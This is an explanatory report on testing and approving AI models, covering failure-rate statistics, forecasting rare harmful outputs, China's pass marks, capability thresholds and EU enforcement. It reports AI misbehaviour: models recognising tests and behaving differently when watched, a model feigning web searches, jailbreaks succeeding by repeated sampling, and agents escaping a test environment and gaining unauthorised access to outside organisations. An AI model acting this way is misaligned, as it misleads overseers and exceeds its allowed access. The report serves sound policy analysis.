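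A developer's good record provides only modest support for believing that its next model will be safe. If all n of its previous models were safe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be too. For a developer with ten safe models, that is about 92%. This figure assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but developers usually release a new model because it can do more.

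Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours recorded before the repair no longer count in full. Likewise, when an AI developer retrains a model after a bad result, the tests it passed earlier no longer count in full. Running two separately written programs helps less than one might hope, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Using one AI model to check another could fail for the same reason, especially if the two learned from similar data.

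These arguments don't imply one numerical limit for all software. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that they had never set one. They said that the claim testing can support, and the level of confidence in it, depend on the system and the budget. Faster computers had made longer tests practical, but doubts about the test set-up then mattered more. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic and argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

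### What changes with language models

A large AI developer can run millions of test conversations in parallel, so it could establish a limit of one failure per million conversations. That limit may still be too loose, because people send language models billions of queries a day, which would mean thousands of failures daily. A bigger problem is that the zero-failure rule assumes the trials are independent and drawn at random from the situations in which the model will be used.

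Testers usually write their own prompts or choose difficult ones, so their results may be a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see a failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a more representative method at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, including those used in later checks against real use.

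When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Most of its forecasts of the rate itself were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

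One forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service. Their sample also left out business customers and outside software that calls the model directly. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million, and the chance of catching it would be about 10%.

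Attackers choose their prompts deliberately and can keep trying. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that anyone can download. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when each was sent once. When each was sent 10,000 times, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

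Innocent changes of wording also made a large difference. The chance that another model, Phi-4, would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but one of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%. A limit based on ordinary conversations is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. For attackers, it is more useful to measure the time, skill and money they would need to succeed.

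A model's failures are also less independent than a drug's. One patient's allergic reaction doesn't make another patient's more likely. But every copy of a model has the same flaws, and if someone publishes a prompt that defeats the safeguards, thousands of people can use it that day. The failure rate before the prompt was published then doesn't predict the rate afterwards.

Similar prompts can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a developer creates 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 templates, and the model treats every version of a template alike. The developer has effectively run 30 trials, so a test with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 10, not 1 in 1,000.

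Better prompts or tools can also bring out abilities that a test missed, so a clean record is evidence only about what those testers were able to find. Testers may also never try the relevant task, since most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse a model, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seems to have recognised most of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

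A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also looked at the model's written reasoning. In tests for scheming and for cheating at tasks, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. The simulated conversations were much closer to real use, with all three measures of test awareness within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates.

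Suppose a model recognises 99 in 100 tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 of 3,000 clean results would then show how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate would again be about 1 in 10. Making the tests realistic would help far more than running more of the same kind, which would be expensive.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

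Researchers are looking for ways to learn about rare failures without running billions of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that sending it once will produce the unwanted behaviour. A query that has so far produced only refusals might still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 3,000.

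The method uses the ten most dangerous queries in a test to predict how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set. It relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
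|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer who sent each of 1,000 queries once would probably see no harmful answers. But by measuring each query's probability of eliciting a harmful answer, the developer could fill in the first two rows and forecast the other two.

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on Claude models with queries about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low, which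 is more dangerous than being too high.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as later queries and that attackers don't adapt. It could give a developer useful warning of trouble, but a forecast just below the tolerated risk would be weak evidence for approval. A regulator would need to require a forecast that is lower than the tolerated risk by a factor of well over ten.

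Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability of harmful answers with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and correct for how much more often it gives them than the original does. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Under the zero-failure rule, a developer would need 30,000 trials without a failure to set an upper limit at that level.

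This technique requires access to the model's internal workings, and the experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids building an unsafe version by sampling only from the original model and spending more of the effort on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends estimates of this kind to models whose internals the tester cannot see, including two frontier models, but it measures only excessive use of computing resources.

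A regulator could reasonably ask developers to use such methods for known dangers. They help less with unknown ones, because someone must first define the behaviour and choose the prompts.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Testing a model on its own doesn't show how much it helps a person. Researchers can measure that with a randomised trial, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and didn't have the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

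Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

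Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This is evidence against AI having tripled the success rate, but AI could still have doubled it or cut it by three-quarters.

The study was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them about 90% power. But only 6.6% succeeded without AI. At that rate, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

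Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is probably a better guide than the main result, even though they planned the analysis only after seeing the data.

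The trial does not establish how dangerous today's models are. The models it used are now more than a year old, and the participants may not have used them as effectively as possible, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the results as a worst case.

This trial is not enough to establish with 95% confidence whether AI at least doubles a novice's chance of success, so it would not suffice for a developer who had to show that it doesn't or a regulator who had to show that it does.

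A larger trial could settle that question. If the starting success rate is 6.6%, a trial would need about 425 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. To have the same chance of detecting an increase of one percentage point, the limit in the earlier example of marginal risk, it would need about 14,000 in each group, and no regulator could expect an eight-week laboratory trial of that size for every new model.

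### What a test report should contain

Even when a decisive test is impossible, a regulator can fairly demand enough information to see how much a test proves. A report should give:

- **The claim**, written before testing, including the behaviour, the users and the conditions it covers. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the results from real use, so a large developer can do this.
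- **The sample size**, with an explanation of how the testers chose the prompts and how many were really independent.
- **An interval or upper limit**. "No failures in 300 trials" should become "a failure rate of at most 1 in 100, with 95% confidence, under these test conditions".
- **The power of the test** to detect a problem large enough to matter. A test of 300 prompts has a 95% chance of catching a failure rate of 1 in 100, but only a 26% chance of catching one of 1 in 1,000.
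- **The effort spent on drawing out abilities**, including the testers' skill and hours, the tools they gave the model, the number of attempts, and whether results were still improving when they stopped. The developer should also say how often the model showed signs of recognising the test.

The last item is the hardest to judge from a written report, because even a long list of hours and tools doesn't show that the testers were skilled. A regulator could test them with a model that has a known ability hidden in it. If they failed to find it, their clean results on the real model would deserve much less weight.

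## Test scores and capability limits for models whose uses cannot be listed

Drug and device regulators approve a product for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has none. A regulator therefore has to decide what it is approving, and then what result would be good enough. Governments and developers have tried two passing rules that don't depend on a full list of uses. One is a minimum score on a bank of test questions, and the other is a limit on what a model can do.

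### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the FDA's method could work for the most advanced AI models. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. He and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product before release and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. They argue that this works for drugs because regulators know what the product is, who makes it, which tests the firm has run and roughly what can go wrong. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, so reviewers know to look for it and how to measure it.

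AI models differ from drugs in at least three ways that matter here:

- **The product can change.** A molecule stays the same after approval. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, can train it further on new data. That can alter the risk, as can the tools people connect to it. It also becomes harder to learn from accidents, because a report about one version may reveal little about another.
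- **Nobody can list all the harms.** The economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can name the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. With AI, some of the events may not even be on the list. Carpenter and Ezell compare safety tests to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices.
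- **The harm can spread.** A dangerous model can hurt people who never used it, in countries that never approved it. One country's refusal therefore protects its citizens less than it would with a drug, and developers may move to places with weaker rules.

They don't conclude that approval is impossible. If only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, a regulator could keep track of them, and the operators of large data centres could notice an unreported training run. But cheaper training methods could let many smaller organisations train such models too. Weak rules abroad need not weaken strong ones at home. European drug regulation, for example, was once looser than American regulation, and Europe later tightened its rules.

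American drug regulation developed slowly. The 1906 law let the government act only after a drug was on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Governments could regulate AI in similar stages, first requiring registration and incident reports, then adding the power to refuse approval once they had better tests. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms might happen before then, and that society might not recover from them.

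They name enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the two main obstacles. The second is more serious for setting a threshold, because even a regulator with unlimited powers of inspection would still need to know which test results should lead to a refusal.

### What would the regulator approve?

There are at least four candidates for the thing to be approved:

| Unit of approval | Changes that would require a new approval | Main weakness |
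|---|---|---|
| The weights | Further training, or merging with another model | New tools or weaker safeguards can raise the risk without changing the weights |
| The deployed system, including its tools, safeguards and access rules | New weights, more powerful tools, weaker filters or a wider group of users | It doesn't cover stolen or downloaded copies |
| A class of uses, such as drafting contracts | A use outside the class | Criminals will ignore the permitted uses |
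| The developer | New owners, a change in safety management, or models much more capable than those the licence covers | A well-run company can still release a dangerous model |

Suppose a developer lets an approved chatbot run computer code. The weights are the same, so an approval of the weights would still be valid, but an approval of the deployed system would not. If the developer retrains the model slightly to correct its spelling, a strict rule about weights would require a new approval for a trivial change. Whatever the regulator approves, it therefore needs a rule about which changes are large enough to require a new approval.

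Anthropic has used both a numerical rule and a looser one to decide when a model needs a new assessment. From October 2024, its policy called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of the methods, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. The looser rule avoids wasting effort on minor updates, but outsiders can't easily check whether the company has applied it correctly. A regulator could add a numerical threshold as a backstop, so that a large enough change always led to a review.

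China's system mixes several units of regulation. Providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the authorities. Apps that call an already filed model go through a simpler local registration. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed filing and 481 apps or functions had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina, advises that changing a model's weights or materially altering its safety layer is much more likely to require a full filing than rewriting its prompts. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* notes that the filing figures don't account for model updates, so they can't be used to tell how often models change.

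The deployed system is probably the best main unit of approval, because its tools and safeguards help determine how much harm a model can do. If anyone can download the model, the regulator should test the weights without safeguards, since users can remove them. The regulator could also approve the developer. American bank regulators see hundreds of indicators about each bank every quarter, and similar oversight of AI developers could let developers make small updates without separate reviews.

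### China's pass marks

China's requirements for these public services are unusually specific. They appear in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk, and an answer counts as safe if it contains none of them. The main tests are:

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
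|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | 90% safe on each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark is in the main text, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), had the same question banks and pass marks, but called for separate samples in two kinds of software check.

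The two refusal tests check that a model refuses the questions it should and answers the rest. A model that refused everything would pass the first test but fail the second, so providers can't make a model look safe this way. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as Chinese history, customs and political institutions.

The pass marks do not account for chance. If a model gives 900 safe answers to 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 88% to 92%. A model whose true rate is only 89% has about a 17% chance of passing one such check, and a model at exactly 90% has slightly more than an even chance. A provider would need about 916 safe answers to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. The refusal tests are less precise because their samples are smaller. A model that refuses 285 of 300 questions scores 95%, with an interval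 from about 92% to 97%.

These intervals describe only how the model would do on similar questions. A provider may also know the questions well. The 2024 rules allowed providers to carry out the assessment themselves, and the 2025 standard suggests using banks of risky questions to improve a model during development. If the same questions appear in the final test, the score will be too high.

An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one type of risk. The standard calls for at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, which cover political content, other banned content and discrimination. It calls for at least 20 on each of the other 14, which include invasion of privacy and danger to someone's health. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only 20 on a particular risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A model could answer every question on nine such risks unsafely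 and still score about 91% if its other answers were safe.

A separate pass mark for each risk would help but would require larger samples. Even if all ten answers about privacy were safe, a regulator could be 95% confident only that the model's failure rate on such questions was no more than 26%.

A regulator that accepts a score of 90% accepts a fairly high failure rate on risky questions. This doesn't mean that one in ten of a service's ordinary answers is harmful, because most users ask less risky questions. The score also gives every failure equal weight, so an insult to an occupation counts as much as the promotion of terrorism.

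The biggest omission is what a model can do. In the 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the possible use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard leaves the passage out. Weapons instructions might still count as "other content prohibited by laws", one of the 31 risks. But checking single answers for banned content wouldn't show whether a model could break into a computer network over several days. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities were still focused mainly on information security and controlling content.

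The tests are cheap and repeatable, and a small company can run them. But passing them is very weak evidence that a model can't help cause a catastrophe.

### Limits on dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt. Anthropic adopted such thresholds in September 2023, on an "if-then" principle. If a model reached a threshold, the company would have to strengthen protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

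OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses "early warning" tests to detect when a model is nearing one.

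Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2:

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who could misuse the model | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities |
| What the model could do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, in developing and deploying a weapon |
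| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |
| What Anthropic plans to do | Filter dangerous requests, control access, search for ways around the safeguards and protect the weights from theft | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers |

Crossing either threshold does not by itself stop a release. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses one make a strong argument that misuse won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It expects to meet that recommendation for CB-1, but it does not promise to follow all its recommendations if competitors don't.

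Under Anthropic's policy, no single test score counts as crossing a capability threshold. In 2024 the company dropped its plan to fix the tests in advance, because they might miss new risks or be too cautious. It instead required a case showing that a model was far enough below the threshold. It also removed a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise one. Anthropic's experts now weigh the evidence, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

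### Anthropic's biology judgements in 2026

In its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about the more capable Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

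The wording of CB-2 affects these verdicts. In February 2026, Anthropic defined the threshold as the ability to "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. In May, Anthropic lowered the required damage to roughly the level of COVID-19, which made the threshold easier to cross. But it also replaced significant help with the ability to stand in for a rare expert, which made the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 seems close to the February wording about help, but whether the model would have crossed the February threshold also depends on how destructive the weapons could have been.

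Anthropic said it changed the definition to more closely match the danger it was worried about. That may well be right, since the old phrase "significantly help" could describe a good textbook. But a company that can redefine a limit as its models approach it has much more freedom than an aircraft maker, which can't change the FAA's definition of a catastrophic failure. A regulator should at least require a developer to report how its model would have fared under the old wording.

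MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on tests run by people, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. Such tests probably reflect the real danger better than a multiple-choice exam does, but they are slow, and a poor result could mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

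Anthropic added strong safeguards to Fable 5, which was its most capable model open to the general public, without waiting for it to reach the CB-2 threshold. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Much legitimate research looks similar to work on a weapon, so a broad block was safer than trying to separate the two. The block allowed Anthropic to release the model for other work, but it also withheld help from biologists with harmless questions. A regulator could not have predicted this tradeoff from the threshold alone.

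### When nobody knows whether a model has crossed

In a post about the February revision, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its main example, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

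Anthropic added the relevant safeguards when it was unsure, as it did for CB-1-type risks in May 2025. But its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other developers and governments to act. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce agreement about the danger, but this mostly didn't happen.

A capability threshold therefore needs its own required confidence level. Suppose a developer's experts are 70% sure that a model is below CB-2, and the rule requires 95% confidence. The CB-2 safeguards would be required if the developer had to prove that the model is below the threshold, but not if the regulator had to prove that the model has reached it. A regulator that defined the capability in detail but didn't set the required confidence would leave the most important decision to the developer.

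Thresholds for other dangers have been just as hard to define. For automated AI research, Anthropic looks partly for a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. It revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement.

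### How twelve companies' frameworks compare

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

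Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Their policies concentrate on dangers they have already named, a weakness that Carpenter and Ezell also see in safety testing. Plans for dealing with a loss of control over AI were often descriptions of future research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many also left themselves a lot of discretion, for example by writing that they "may consider" major steps like pausing development.

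The scores measure written commitments, so a careless company with a detailed policy could outscore a careful one with a vague policy. They also depend on the reviewers' judgement, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%. Even so, the low scores are a good reason for a regulator not to adopt a company's framework unchanged as its approval threshold.

Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and that many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. They want each developer to pair a measure of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and to explain why meeting that standard keeps the remaining risk within a stated limit.

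### How much harm either rule allows

An invented example shows why that explanation is necessary. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a dangerous pathogen. Each has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with an unprotected model. If safeguards prevent 90% of the groups from getting useful help, the model adds

10 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.04

successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years on average. If the safeguards stop 99%, it adds one every 250 years. In both cases the model has crossed the same capability threshold, and the developer has added safeguards. If 100 groups were trying instead of ten, the risk would be ten times as high without any change in the model.

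Whether a pass rate is acceptable depends on the harm a failure could cause. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests might be acceptable if the requests are for insults, but not if they are for help with a pathogen, especially when an attacker can keep trying.

Pass rates can still be useful for common and fairly minor harms, for which a regulator can collect large samples and check that a model isn't refusing too much. Capability thresholds can identify the models that need closer study, and a developer can apply them before anyone has been hurt. To decide whether such a model is safe enough to release, the regulator would also have to estimate how many people would try to misuse it, how often the safeguards would fail and how much damage would follow, and then choose how much damage to accept.

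## Limits on the probability of harm from AI

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity over a given period. For example, a regulator might require that a model have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Unlike with a capability threshold, whether a model meets this limit depends on the attackers and the safeguards as well as the model's abilities.

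Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued for such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* in 2024. Their example limits how much an AI system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage, but they don't give figures for the increase or the damage. They discuss assessing risk over 12 months and note that a limit with a narrower scope must be lower. For instance, if ten routes to a mass killing share a limit of 1 in 10,000, the limit for each route can average only 1 in 100,000.

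### Working backwards from harm to capability

A regulator could use a risk threshold directly by estimating a model's risk and refusing to approve the model if the estimate is above the threshold. Koessler and colleagues advise companies against relying mainly on this method for now, because risk estimates for AI are too unreliable. They recommend that a company set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base most of its decisions on the capability thresholds. If the estimates improve, decisions should rely more directly on risk thresholds. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

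To apply this advice, a developer would describe how a model could lead to the harm, estimate how much ability would push the risk over the limit, and set the capability threshold below that point. Testers would then only have to check whether a model reaches the threshold. The estimate could still be badly wrong, but the developer would make it before having a finished model it wanted to sell.

The main advantage of this approach is that it gives a reason for the capability threshold. Without some idea of the risk, nobody can explain why the threshold should be set at helping a science graduate rather than helping a team of specialists. But if the number of would-be attackers changes, the developer has to redo the calculation because the reason may no longer hold.

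### Which numbers people have proposed

Later work has mostly avoided giving values for X and Y. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends wide safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds, but deliberately gives no definitive likelihoods. The researchers explain that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to span a very broad range instead of giving a clear threshold. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, also found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

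Most proposed numerical limits apply to something easier to measure than risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that tests AI models, includes a tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The template calls for measures such as strong protection against theft and identity checks on customers who want the most dangerous abilities. METR warns that these measures may not be enough for the tier, and the tier's definition includes no estimate of how many attacks would follow or how much damage they would do.

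OpenAI and xAI have also each specified part of a limit. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. In August 2025, xAI said it would accept a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That rate doesn't account for severity, so a query that could lead to one death counts the same as one that could lead to a million.

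### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or a loss of control over AI. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its safety chapter often requires methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

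Under the Code, a developer divides each main systemic risk into tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities and set before the assessment. At least one tier must be beyond what the developer's models can already do. The developer explains which risks it will accept, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead with a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. The Code does not set the size of the margin, and it lets developers express risk in words such as "moderate" instead of as a probability.

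The developer also chooses how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. This benefit is limited because a company can rewrite its framework between releases. Anthropic, for example, redefined its threshold for new biological weapons within about three months.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code's requirements with the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published between April and September 2025. Meta had declined to sign the Code. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its practices matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). However, publishing the companies' limits doesn't make them comparable. For biological risks, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI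 Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and report formats.

### The AI Office's first four months

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

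So far the office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

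By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

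More access would help with that problem. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. But Lena points out that the EU AI Office would still be enforcing definitions that the companies partly wrote. An inspector can establish that a developer broke its own limit, but has no common figure for judging whether that limit was too loose.

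### An illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000 a year

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a model helps cause an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and that people have a billion conversations with the model each day. Spread evenly over a year's conversations, the limit is

(1/10,000) ÷ (365 × 1,000,000,000) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶

per conversation. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years of conversations without a single disaster.

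The regulator can instead divide the limit along the chain of events that leads to an attack. Suppose 100 groups a year make a serious attempt, and each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with the model's full help and almost none without it. If the safeguards fail to stop 1 attempt in 1,000, the yearly risk is

100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

which just meets the limit. The same calculation gives a capability threshold. With no safeguards at all, the model could raise each group's chance of success by only 1 in a million before the total reached the limit. Any model that helps more than that needs safeguards.

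Showing that a failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each trial must represent a whole attempt, which here means everything a group does to get help, possibly over months, rather than a single prompt. If each prompt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, a group that sent 1,000 prompts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A proper trial would therefore need a skilled team with time to keep trying. At $50,000 a trial, 3,000 trials would cost $150 million.

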